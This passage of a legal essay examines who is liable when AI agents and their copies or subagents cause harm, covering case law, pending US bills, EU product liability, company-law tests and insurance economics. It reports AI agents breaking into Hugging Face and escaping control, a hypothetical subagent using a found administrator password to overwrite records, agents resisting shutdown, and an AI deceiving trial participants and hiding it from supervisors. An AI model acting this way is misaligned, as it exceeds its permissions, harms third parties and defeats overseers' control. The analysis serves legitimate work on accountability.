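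Under the Restatement, only a "person" can be a principal or a legal agent. Section 1.04 limits the word to humans, organisations, governments and other entities that can hold rights and owe obligations. The commentary describes computer programs as instrumentalities of the people who use them, and treats a program's malfunction like any other instrument's. On this view, the retailer's agent group contains no legal agents. The retailer acted through fourteen running programs, and each outside firm acted through its own.

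Treating agents as tools works well for contracts. Nearly all American states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which programs can form a contract even if no human reviewed what they did. The supplier can therefore hold the retailer to a saucepan order that a copy placed.

The tool view works less well for accidents. If a van's brakes fail, a court asks whether the owner maintained them carelessly or the manufacturer made them badly. If the driver is careless, the driver's employer is liable even if it did nothing wrong. So if a retailer's clerk damages a supplier's records, the supplier has to prove only that the clerk was careless, but if a program damages them, the supplier has to prove that some company was careless or that the program was defective. Unless courts adjust the rules, the retailer could reduce its liability by replacing the clerk with software.

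In this case the supplier has good arguments that the retailer was careless. The retailer handed out a login that could change records when the job only required reading them, and it let its copies pass the login on. The supplier may also have a contract claim. If its terms forbid users to alter records, the retailer broke them through its software, and the supplier doesn't have to prove carelessness.

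Someone without a contract would be in a weaker position. American and English courts usually don't award negligence damages for financial loss alone, and they have disagreed about whether lost data counts as property damage.

### Four answers from legal scholars

The philosopher Matthew Oliver argues that programs should not count as legal agents, because agency law exists largely to deal with conflicts of interest and a program has no finances of its own to put ahead of its user's. Kolt quotes Oliver's warning that a program built to care about its own resources would have the conflict of interest that agency law is meant to address.

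Kolt nevertheless finds agency law useful for describing what goes wrong. An AI agent often knows more than its user about what it is doing, may exceed its instructions, and may serve its developer's interests over the user's. Delegation also raises questions such as whether a subagent should report only to the agent that created it or also to the human at the start of the chain.

Kolt doubts that the usual remedies will work. Bonuses and fines motivate people who care about money, but AI agents do not care about it by default, and many of their failures come from incompetence rather than disloyalty. If humans closely watched agents that act at great speed and scale, they would lose the benefit of using them. Other AI agents could watch them instead, but they have similar weaknesses. Dismissal, the ordinary last resort, may be costly if a business depends on the agent, and may fail if the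 agent can resist being shut down. Kolt concludes that governing AI agents will require new technical and legal infrastructure.

These difficulties mostly concern penalties aimed at the AI agent. A court can still fine the retailer or the developer, and both can change the software. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin take this approach in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). Many legal rules depend on what someone intended, and Ayres and Balkin think current AI agents do not have intentions as humans do. They would have courts hold the people and companies behind the AI to objective standards, such as reasonable care. They also argue that nobody should owe a lower duty of care because they use an AI agent instead of a human one.

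A third proposal, from Mihailis Diamantis in *Employed Algorithms* (2023), would treat some algorithms like employees. A company would answer for an algorithm that it controls and seeks to benefit from. Under this test, the retailer would answer for its copies and probably for the subagent on the cheaper model, since it could have restricted both and wanted the work done. The developer also profits from the model and controls its training, so more than one company may count as the employer.

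Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that ordinary liability law needs only refinement. Herbosch disagrees with the many scholars who think AI breaks the rules on causation because nobody can fully predict or explain its output. Medicine, Herbosch argues, has long raised the same problem. A patient who received poor treatment might have died anyway, and courts have found ways to decide such cases. Herbosch finds that AI is mostly like other products, and that the real difficulties lie mainly in very complex systems and in those whose benefits go largely to people other than their users.

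The medical comparison is a good answer to the claim that unpredictable software makes causation impossible to prove. But hospitals usually record who treated a patient and when, and a delegation chain may leave no comparable record. Herbosch also limits the argument to existing and foreseeable AI, described as systems that perform specific, targeted tasks. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 found collaborators and assigned them work, which goes beyond that description.

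These views lead to different results if the retailer takes more care. Suppose it issues a login that can only read records, but the subagent finds an administrator's password in a shared folder and uses it to overwrite the records. A negligence claim against the retailer would be weak. Under Ayres and Balkin's approach, a court could still make the retailer pay if a reasonable human clerk would not have used that password.

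### What courts and legislatures have decided so far

In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for wrong information from its website chatbot. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death, and it wrongly replied that travellers could apply for the discount after flying. Air Canada refused to pay and argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and it awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages.

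The decision came from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts. It also concerned one chatbot on the defendant's own website, so nobody had to work out whose software had produced the statement. Still, the decision suggests that courts would have little sympathy for the retailer if it blamed its subagent.

*Mobley v. Workday* raised the opposite possibility, that the software supplier is the customer's legal agent. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software, and alleged that it rejected him because of his race, age and disabilities. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let him sue Workday because American discrimination laws cover employers' agents, and the employers had allegedly delegated to Workday their traditional task of rejecting or advancing candidates. In 2025, the judge also allowed the age claim to proceed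 on behalf of other applicants.

The ruling allowed the case to go ahead and did not decide whether Workday had discriminated. The judge treated Workday itself, not its program, as the legal agent. If other courts extended this reasoning beyond discrimination law, a vendor that makes decisions for a customer could be directly liable to third parties. A developer that only licenses a model for the retailer to run would be harder to hold liable this way.

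California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars the argument that Air Canada tried. No one who developed, modified or used an AI system can defend a claim by asserting that the AI caused the harm autonomously. So the retailer and the two developers could not avoid the supplier's claim by proving that no human told the subagent to overwrite anything.

The statute removes one defence but doesn't create a new right to sue, so the supplier must still establish negligence, a defective product or some other ground. Defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it, or that someone else was more at fault. In a long delegation chain, the retailer and the developer can use these arguments to blame each other, with the retailer pointing to the model and the developer to the login.

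### When every copy has the same defect

Product liability lets an injured person sue a manufacturer without a contract, and often without proving carelessness. American law was long unclear on whether software counts as a product, and the Future of Life Institute says courts are still unsure about AI models. Some judges have been willing to treat AI models as products. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a court let a product liability claim against a chatbot's developer proceed, according to the UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*.

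American law distinguishes between manufacturing and design defects. A cracked bottle has a manufacturing defect because it differs from what the maker intended, and the maker is liable no matter how careful it was. If every bottle is too thin, the design is defective, and many states require the claimant to show that the maker could reasonably have used a safer one.

Copies of a model run from the same weights, so no copy differs from the rest the way a cracked bottle differs from others in its batch. A flaw in the weights looks like a design defect, and the claimant would need experts to explain how the developer could have trained the model differently. Herbosch argues that courts should instead treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, which would let the claimant point to the flawed data rather than propose a better model. This approach fits poorly when the developer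 used exactly the data it meant to use.

Copies of a model share its defects. If one customer proves that the model tends to overwrite records it should only read, later claimants could use the same evidence, and the developer might face thousands of claims at once.

The supplier would still have to prove that the tendency caused its own loss. Instances with the same weights can behave differently because of their instructions, their tools and what other agents tell them. During the Hugging Face incident, some copies joined the attack and others refused. It would therefore need evidence about both the model and the brief the subagent received.

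The Court of Justice of the European Union has relaxed this requirement for some physical products. In *Boston Scientific* (2015), a manufacturer found that some of its pacemakers might fail without warning. The court held that all devices from the same series could count as defective without proof that a particular patient's device was faulty. It relied on the exceptional danger to patients, so its reasoning would apply more naturally to an AI that controls medical equipment than to one that orders household goods.

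The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including AI. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it will apply to products put on the market or into service after that date. Manufacturers are liable for defects even if they were not at fault, and a company that substantially modifies a product can become liable as its manufacturer. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can recover the whole amount from any of them.

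The directive also lets a claimant with a plausible case ask a court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds. If the defendant refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

None of this would help the supplier. Only people ("natural persons") can claim compensation under the directive, for death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. A householder might have a claim if the subagent had wiped their family photographs. A company that loses $2 million because its ordering system fails must rely on contract or national negligence law.

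### When nobody kept the messages

The supplier's log doesn't show what the copy told the subagent, and both have ended. Three accounts would fit what the supplier can see:

- The copy asked for a list of differences, and the cheaper model overwrote the records anyway. The supplier would look to that model's developer.
- The copy told the subagent to make the lists match by any means. The fault might lie with the first developer's model or with the retailer's original instructions.
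- A file in the supplier's own catalogue contained text that the subagent mistook for an instruction. The retailer would argue that the supplier was partly to blame.

The supplier can still sue the retailer for giving out a login with too much access, since that claim does not depend on the missing messages. But the supplier probably can't prove a case against either developer. The retailer has the same problem if it pays the supplier and then seeks a contribution from the developers.

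Courts sometimes help claimants who cannot know what happened. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder. California's highest court required the doctors and nurses who had been in charge of him to explain their conduct. A judge could similarly ask the retailer and both developers to explain what the agents did. But the surgical staff could say what they had seen, whereas these companies may know no more than the supplier does.

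In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters had both carelessly fired towards a companion, and one of them hit him in the eye. The same court held both liable unless one could prove that the other's shot had hit him. This rule works where every defendant was careless, so it wouldn't let the supplier sue all the companies behind the seventeen agents, most of which had nothing to do with the mistake.

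American courts can also punish a party for destroying evidence, but generally only if it should have expected a lawsuit at the time. The retailer's software deleted the subagent's working memory before anyone at the retailer knew about the damage. Unless a contract or regulation required the retailer to keep the messages, it could discard them without penalty.

A second paper from the Future of Life Institute (2026) argues for strict liability because victims find it nearly impossible to prove negligence or defects when a few laboratories hold the information about design, training and safety choices. Even under strict liability, the supplier would need to prove whose model caused the harm, which the missing messages would have shown.

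### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face incident. Because OpenAI both developed and deployed the agents, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, doesn't have to decide which agent did what, or whether any of them was OpenAI's legal agent. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the episode "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face".

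The lawsuit names the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and up to 100 unidentified people or companies as defendants. Its central allegation is that the attack was foreseeable. The state argues that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them without proper oversight in an environment with known weaknesses. The California Attorney General also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If so, OpenAI would find it harder to argue that nobody could have expected the July attack.

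California relies on two theories:

- **Public nuisance.** This covers conduct that interferes with the health, safety or comfort of a whole community, and the state wants the court to order OpenAI to end the danger.
- **Unfair competition.** California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair and misleading business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled its users and the public about how safely it tested its models.

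Courts have disagreed about how far public nuisance extends. In 2017, a California appeal court upheld an order for three companies to pay for removing lead paint from homes, because they had promoted it despite knowing the danger. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids and declined to extend nuisance law to the sale of products. California's complaint is about what OpenAI did on its own computers, which is closer to the traditional nuisance case of a factory polluting a river.

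The state also wants the surrender of profits and an injunction, a court order to stop the unlawful practices, according to Stanciuc's *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (2026). It seeks the return of money that people and organisations lost, and penalties of $2,500 per violation against each defendant, according to Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026).

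The size of those penalties depends on what the court counts as a violation. Eighty losses of control at $2,500 each would total $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. California courts have sometimes counted each person who received a misleading statement as a separate violation, and a million misled users would bring the maximum to $2.5 billion. Civil penalties go to public funds, so Hugging Face would have to bring its own claim for damages.

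OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge every major laboratory has identified. In a statement to CNBC that Smalley quotes, the company pointed to its technical report, the independent investigation it had commissioned, its notices to affected organisations and its stronger safeguards, and promised to keep working with Bonta's office. But according to the California Attorney General, OpenAI answered subpoenas with a little public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. A private claimant would probably find it even harder to get the evidence.

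On 22 November, Bonta defended the suit in a newsletter, accusing OpenAI of putting "growth and speed ahead of safety" (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). Defendants in California normally have 30 days after receiving a complaint to respond in court, so the case is still at an early stage. Florida had sued OpenAI in June over harm to consumers. Its Attorney General also relies on public nuisance and seeks to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable.

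### Lawsuits or new rules

The Trump administration would rather leave AI safety to lawsuits than write new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". But Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that legal experts doubt whether current law makes the creators liable. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, fears that an AI agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that no one would be held responsible.

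Hacking illustrates the problem. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the Hugging Face incident, they would read like an indictment with a confession attached. But to convict someone under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Johnson (2026) points out in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that no human at OpenAI asked the agents to hack anyone. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson he would not bring a charge under the law as it stands.

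Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, disagreed. Kajunju thinks only the first company to suffer such an incident can say it didn't know what its agents might do. But knowing that agents sometimes break out is different from knowing that particular agents are breaking into a particular company, so a prosecutor would be taking a risk.

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to fill the gap. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make both the operators and the developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). According to Stanciuc, developers would be liable under the bill only if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. Hawley's call for new regulation put him at odds with the White House and much of his own party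 (Roll Call, 2026, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*).

Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act goes further. The bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026), and would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. The supplier would then have a much stronger claim against a developer, but the developer would pay for some harm that only the retailer could have prevented.

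The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley introduced with Senator Dick Durbin in 2025, would create a federal product liability claim for harm from AI systems. Bexis (2025), on a drug and device law blog, notes that the bill has no separate claim for manufacturing defects, which leaves little room for Herbosch's argument about training data. The bill would make deployers liable if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), a deployer could ask the court to dismiss the claim if the developer was available and able to pay.

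The retailer did neither. Its mistake was issuing too powerful a login, so the bill would direct the claim towards the developers even though the retailer could have prevented the loss most easily. The supplier might not be able to sue under the bill at all. A Senate Judiciary Committee summary lists the US attorney general, state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals as those who may sue, and doesn't mention companies.

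Another draft, the Trump America AI Act, would require both developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm, as Stone explains in *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*. This would fit the retailer example better, because a court could examine the login and the model in the same case. CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* describes a bill from Senator Mark Warner that would have AI agents act like fiduciaries, who must put their clients' interests first. That would protect the retailer if its purchasing agent served someone else's interests, but it would not protect the supplier, who is not the agent's client.

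Any of these bills that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce it.

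## How far do the rules for parent companies fit agents that create agents?

Unlike a subagent, a subsidiary is a legal person. Blycha and colleagues point out that registration gives every new subsidiary its own legal identity and directors. In the retailer example, the saucepan copy had no directors, owned nothing and could not owe the supplier money.

So no corporate veil separates the retailer from its copies today. If a court finds the retailer liable for the $2 million, the supplier can claim against everything the retailer owns, without proving deception or any other abuse. In that respect, creating a copy exposes a company to more risk than creating a subsidiary.

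In another respect, a company is less exposed to liability for a copy than for a subsidiary. A subsidiary that carelessly harms someone owes the damages itself, and the court only has to decide whether the parent must pay too. If a copy does the same harm, nobody owes anything until the court finds a reason to hold a human or a company liable.

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) illustrates this gap with an imaginary agent called CreatorBot. A user asks it for a report on market trends, and it starts several ScraperBots that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user can argue that the request was too general to count as copying, and that they knew of no infringement and could not supervise the ScraperBots. The developer can reply that its product has many lawful uses. These are copyright defences, and the retailer would find it harder to escape a negligence claim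 because it issued too powerful a login. Mukherjee and Chang want courts to "pierce the veil of autonomy", meaning to look past an agent's independence to the human choices that shaped it.

### Two uses for company law

The rules on parents and subsidiaries apply directly when someone runs agents through a company. Suppose the retailer gives a new subsidiary $100,000, and the subsidiary licenses the model, rents the computers and runs the purchasing agent. A corporate veil now separates the retailer from the subsidiary, so the supplier faces the same difficulties as the claimants in *Walkovszky* and *Adams v Cape*.

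An agent might even form the company itself. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) describes a hypothetical "Orphan AI" that sets up Orphan, Inc. The paper assumes that the law permits this. The firm that owns the AI may have been unable to foresee or prevent the loss of control, but the paper argues that a court could still hold the firm responsible under strict liability.

Company law can also be a model for deciding which human or firm is the "parent" of an agent that has no company of its own. The share register usually shows who a subsidiary's parent is. An agent group has no shares, so the buyer, the retailer and the developer are all possible parents.

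The table shows how the company-law tests apply to three delegates, assuming in each case that the delegate caused the supplier's loss. The helper in the middle column had a login that only let it read records, but it found and used an administrator's password.

| Test | Exact copy | Helper with narrow permissions | Freight firm's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control (*Walkovszky*) | Retailer | Retailer | Freight firm, and its owner only if there was abuse |
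| Adequate capital (*Walkovszky* dissent) | Retailer | Retailer | Perhaps the freight firm's owner |
| Running the operation (*Bestfoods*) | Retailer, if issuing the login counts | Probably nobody | Freight firm |
| Promised supervision (*Vedanta*) | Retailer or developer, depending on who made the promise | Retailer or developer, depending on who made the promise | Freight firm, or a retailer that claimed to supervise it |
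| Presumed decisive influence (*Akzo Nobel*) | Retailer | Retailer | Freight firm |

The table omits the buyer because an employee acting for a company is not its parent. Someone who uses an agent service at home is a harder case. The user chooses the task, but the vendor usually decides which tools the agent has and whether it can start copies, so most of these tests would point to the vendor.

### An exact copy

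The saucepan copy has no money or accounts of its own, works under the retailer's login and takes instructions from the retailer's purchasing agent. If it were a company, an American judge could easily call it the retailer's alter ego. But every copy has these features, so a judge can't use the usual factors to distinguish a careful deployer from a careless one. The capital test doesn't help either, because a copy always has too little capital.

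The *Bestfoods* test is harder to satisfy. The retailer set a budget and a general aim, and the Supreme Court regarded such acts as normal for an owner. No employee knew that agents were reconciling stock lists. If the test is read literally, the reconciliation had no operator, because only agents managed it. A court could avoid this result by looking for the human decision closest to the harm, which here was to issue a login that could change records.

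The English negligence cases make the developer a more plausible parent. In *Chandler*, it mattered that Cape knew more about asbestos than its subsidiary did, and a developer usually knows more than a retailer about how its model tends to fail. If the developer also advertised that it watched for destructive actions, *Vedanta* would support a claim against it for failing to do so. In *Okpabi*, an error in Shell's compulsory policies could cause harm across the whole group, much as a flaw in a model's weights can affect every copy. But the developer did not know what login the retailer had issued, so it may not have been able to foresee this accident.

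*Akzo Nobel* is the most practical model. A legislature could presume that whoever starts an agent group has decisive influence over every copy in it. The supplier would only have to prove who started the group, and the retailer could not avoid liability by showing that it didn't know what its copies were doing.

The legislature would have to choose a fact that triggers the presumption, as share ownership does for subsidiaries. A better choice than ownership of the weights is the power to start and stop the copies and set their permissions, because the retailer has that power and could have used it to prevent the loss. If ownership of the weights were the trigger, the developer would answer for the copies that every customer runs, although the developer of a licensed model often could not have prevented the loss.

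A presumption covering the whole group would also avoid a problem that arises when courts judge agents one at a time. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes a developer with two chatbots. A user shows one of them signs of being suicidal, and a week later asks the other for information that could be used for self-harm. The second chatbot has no record of the first conversation, so it may have done nothing unreasonable.

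Agents that divide up a task could often be in this position. One of the retailer's copies might read a notice from the supplier forbidding changes to its records, while the saucepan copy never sees it. Ramakrishnan thinks it would be strained to treat several models as a single agent. He wants courts to ask whether the developer behaved reasonably, and they could also ask whether the retailer behaved reasonably in how its copies shared warnings.

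### A helper with narrow permissions

The tests give the most different results for the helper that found an administrator's password. The retailer's most closely related decision was to issue a login that could only read records, which was sensible. *Bestfoods* and ordinary negligence would therefore probably not make the retailer pay, but the control test and the presumption of influence would.

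Under *Akzo Nobel*, a parent can defend itself by proving that its subsidiary decided its own conduct. If deployers had the same defence, the retailer would argue that an agent that ignored its permissions was acting independently. Deployers would then escape liability when their agents had been hardest to control. A rule for agents would have to state that ignoring permissions does not prove independence.

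The helper also runs on another developer's model. Gabison and Xian (2025) warn in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* that making only the orchestrator liable gives nobody a reason to improve the subagents. Here, the retailer would pay for the orchestrator's choices, and the developer of the helper's cheaper model would have little reason to fix it unless the retailer could switch models or recover some of the money.

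### An outside firm's agent

Of the three agents, the freight firm's is the most like a subsidiary, because a company with its own assets runs it. Blycha and colleagues distinguish between an agent that another agent creates and an existing agent that takes on part of a task. For an existing agent, they mainly ask whether somebody authorised the delegation.

The retailer doesn't own the freight firm, set its agent's permissions or see its logs, so it is a customer rather than a parent company. Gabison and Xian note that the retailer could still be liable for choosing or monitoring the agent carelessly. If the retailer found the agent through a platform that connects agents from different firms, the platform might share the liability, depending on how much control it had.

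The freight firm has only $40,000, so the supplier would like to hold its owner liable. On Judge Fuld's reasoning in *Walkovszky*, the firm's thin capital would not be enough for that. Carlton had at least bought the insurance that the law required for each taxi, whereas the freight firm has no insurance and breaks no rule by going without it.

Judge Keating would have asked whether the loss was certain to arise in the ordinary course of business. If each agent has a 2% chance of causing an accident in a given year, an accident is far from certain for a firm with one agent, but a firm with a hundred should expect about two a year. Under Keating's test, the owner could become liable simply because the firm started more copies without adding capital.

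### Why a small company skips the precaution

These questions matter most when the company running the agent can't pay. Shavell (1986) gave the standard economic analysis in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. An injurer with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because it cannot lose more than it has. It may therefore take too little care and start risky activities it would avoid if it had to pay for all the harm.

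Suppose the supplier's $2 million loss has a 2% chance of happening each year, and that the company running the agent could prevent it by spending $15,000 a year on safer logins. The expected harm is 2% of $2 million, or $40,000, so the precaution is well worth buying. Whether the company buys it depends on how much the company could lose:

| Who is liable | Most it can lose | Expected liability per year | Buys the $15,000 precaution? |
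|---|---|---|---|
| One company with $100,000 | $100,000 | $2,000 | No |
| One of ten companies with $10,000 each | $10,000 | $200 | No |
| A parent that must pay in full | $2,000,000 | $40,000 | Yes |

An owner who splits one company into ten still has $100,000 in total, but only the company whose agent causes the accident has to pay. The split cuts the expected liability by nine-tenths and leaves the danger to the supplier unchanged. The supplier would recover 0.5% of its loss instead of 5%.

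A company needs at least $750,000 at stake before the precaution pays for itself, because 2% of $750,000 is $15,000. A parent with that much would take proper care even though it could not compensate the supplier in full.

The calculation leaves out reputation, lost customers and managers who want to avoid doing harm. But a lack of assets seems to affect how real companies behave. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that studies of environmental liability have found strong evidence of this effect.

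*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the same problem by the fraction of the social cost that a deployer bears. In this example, the fraction is 5% for the single company and 0.5% for one of the ten. The paper adds that even a deployer that bears the full cost may check its agents too little, because it pays for all the checking while other firms share the benefit of the tools and safety knowledge it produces.

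### Strict liability for whoever starts the group

One remedy would make whoever starts a group of agents strictly liable for all the harm its copies and subagents cause. A supplier harmed by a retailer's agents would not need to know which copy had acted, as long as it could trace every suspected copy to the retailer.

Strict liability would also give the retailer a reason to limit the number of copies. Gabison and Xian note that a principal may be liable for assigning a task carelessly, but usually not for delegating too many tasks. A court applying negligence might therefore examine the retailer's login without asking whether the retailer needed twelve copies. Under strict liability, the retailer would pay for any accidents the extra copies cause.

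But strict liability can't make a company pay money it doesn't have, and Shavell found that it encourages care less effectively than negligence when a company's assets can't cover the harm. Suppose the $15,000 precaution only halves the yearly risk, from 2% to 1%. It is still worth buying because it prevents $20,000 of expected harm. Under strict liability, a company must have at least $1.5 million to lose before the precaution pays for itself, since 1% of $1.5 million is $15,000. Under negligence, taking the precaution frees the company from liability altogether, so $750,000 is enough, since 2% of $750,000 is $15,000.

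Ramakrishnan applies this point to catastrophes. A developer with less than $1 trillion can release a model in a way that has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, or in a more profitable way that has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, a developer that takes more care might persuade a jury that it isn't liable.

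Ramakrishnan also fears that strict liability would suppress activities that benefit people who don't pay for them. A freely downloadable model with hacking skills might help defenders more than attackers, but the developer would have to pay for the damage from attacks and would earn nothing from the better defences. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that governments can reward such benefits with grants, tax credits or prizes, which they can target better than an exemption from liability. The concern about over-deterrence is weaker for the retailer because most of the benefit of cheaper restocking goes to the retailer and its customers, so it can weigh that benefit against the risk.

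Another objection is that a deployer may have to pay for harm that nobody could have prevented. Weil sees such harm as a reason to prefer strict liability. According to Ramakrishnan, Weil argues that negligence doesn't cover behaviour that current science cannot predict or prevent, because a court can't name a precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing the model can itself be negligent if the remaining danger is too great, just as a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use.

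Ramakrishnan looked for cases in which an AI developer argued that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, and found none. The developers argued instead that they had taken reasonable precautions. But these early lawsuits are mostly about chatbots' conversations with users. A retailer whose subagent hired a stranger's agent might more convincingly claim that it could not have foreseen the harm.

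Arbel and colleagues doubt that liability for humans alone can prevent such harm. They compare this approach to a legal system in which Wal-Mart could be liable for an employee's murderous rampage but the employee could not. Wal-Mart often cannot know what an employee is planning, but the employee can decide not to do it. The comparison holds only if an AI agent would respond to its own penalties, so they propose using A-corps, companies that humans own and AIs run, to give groups of agents assets they could lose.

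### Joint liability along the chain

Another remedy, joint and several liability, would let the supplier claim the whole loss from any company that contributed to it. Those companies would then split the cost among themselves. Gabison and Xian expect courts to use this rule when they can't separate what each agent caused.

Suppose a court finds the retailer 50% responsible for the $2 million, the freight firm 30% and the developer 20%. If each owed only its own share, the freight firm would owe $600,000 but could pay only $40,000, and the supplier would recover $1.44 million. Under joint liability, the supplier would recover everything, and the retailer and the developer would cover the missing $560,000. Both would have reason to insist that the freight firm buy insurance, or to stop dealing with it. Small firms, including some with safe agents, might lose business as a result.

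The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) combines joint liability with strict liability, but only for the developers of the most powerful models. Its model bill covers harm on the scale of 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, significant disruption of critical infrastructure or $1 billion in property damage. Developers in the chain would each be liable for the whole harm, then divide the cost according to how much each contributed. They could not use contracts to pass the cost to their customers.

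The supplier's $2 million loss is far below the bill's threshold for property damage, and the bill exempts deployers such as the retailer. The bill also applies strict liability to disasters large enough to bankrupt a developer, but Ramakrishnan thinks a negligence rule would give better incentives in those cases.

Dividing the cost is difficult whichever rule applies. Mukherjee and Chang propose drawing a graph that links the people, companies and AI systems involved, and examining what goals each system pursued, what it could predict and what safeguards it had. A court would use the graph to divide responsibility among developers, deployers, users and firms that adapted the model. This could work for the retailer if it had kept every brief its copies wrote, including the saucepan copy's message to the subagent, which would be the most important link in the graph.

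Under joint liability, missing evidence hurts the supplier less, because it can recover before the companies have settled their shares. The companies must still argue over those shares afterwards without that evidence. They could agree on shares in their contracts, as Gabison and Xian suggest, but a purchasing agent that hires three firms in a minute may not negotiate such terms.

### Minimum capital and compulsory insurance

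A government could require every company that runs agents to hold enough money to pay for the harm the agents might do. Shavell objects that this would exclude some companies that ought to operate. His example is a chemical plant that could cause losses of several million dollars, but has expected losses of only about $100,000 because accidents are rare. Some firms would willingly pay the $100,000 but do not have $2 million in assets.

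The same problem would affect a small shop that wanted a purchasing agent. A requirement to hold $2 million would prevent the shop from using one, although the expected harm is $40,000 a year without the precaution and zero with it. A $750,000 minimum would be enough to encourage the precaution in this example but would leave most of a loss unpaid. The right amount would also depend on the number of agents, which a company can increase tenfold and reduce again within an hour.

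Compulsory insurance avoids the need for a large reserve by charging the company a regular premium for a rare loss that it could otherwise mostly ignore. A fair premium for the $2 million loss, before the insurer's own costs, would be $40,000 a year. A company with $100,000 would not buy this insurance voluntarily, because $38,000 of the premium would pay for losses it would never have to bear. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* explains that this is why governments need to make insurance compulsory.

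The effect on safety depends on whether the insurer can check the logins. If it can, it can charge $40,000 to a company with unsafe logins and almost nothing to one that has taken the precaution, so the company would spend the $15,000 on the precaution. If it can't, both companies pay the same premium and have full cover, so neither has a financial reason to take care. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) reached the same conclusion, and found that compulsory insurance can weaken the incentive to reduce risk when insurers cannot observe care.

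An insurer could inspect a login setting fairly easily but would find it harder to predict what a copy will write in a subagent's brief. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) concludes that general-purpose agents are not insurable by themselves. It proposes insuring a monitored piece of work instead, with a particular customer, a defined role and a record of what the agent does. Existing cyber policies mainly cover break-ins, outages and professional errors, so if a government required cover now, few insurers might sell the right kind.

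Copies also make it harder to spread the risk. An insurer that covers a thousand retailers normally relies on only a few having an accident in the same year. If they all use the same model, a single flaw could produce hundreds of claims in a week.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Some disasters would be too large for any company or insurer to pay for. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* explains that once damages would bankrupt a company, it has no financial reason to care how much worse the harm might be. To address this, Gabriel Weil proposes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that companies be charged for a catastrophe when a smaller accident reveals that they had risked one.

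In Weil's example, an AI system runs a trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or coerces participants and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. A court finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost is $2 billion, so each of the hundred participants would receive an extra $20 million in punitive damages.

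The Hugging Face intrusion resembles the kind of accident Weil has in mind, because the agents did limited damage in a way that suggested they could have done more. Under this proposal, a court would have to estimate how likely a much worse outcome had been. Weil accepts that this is difficult, but argues that regulators face the same problem and have to make their estimate before anyone has seen how the system fails.

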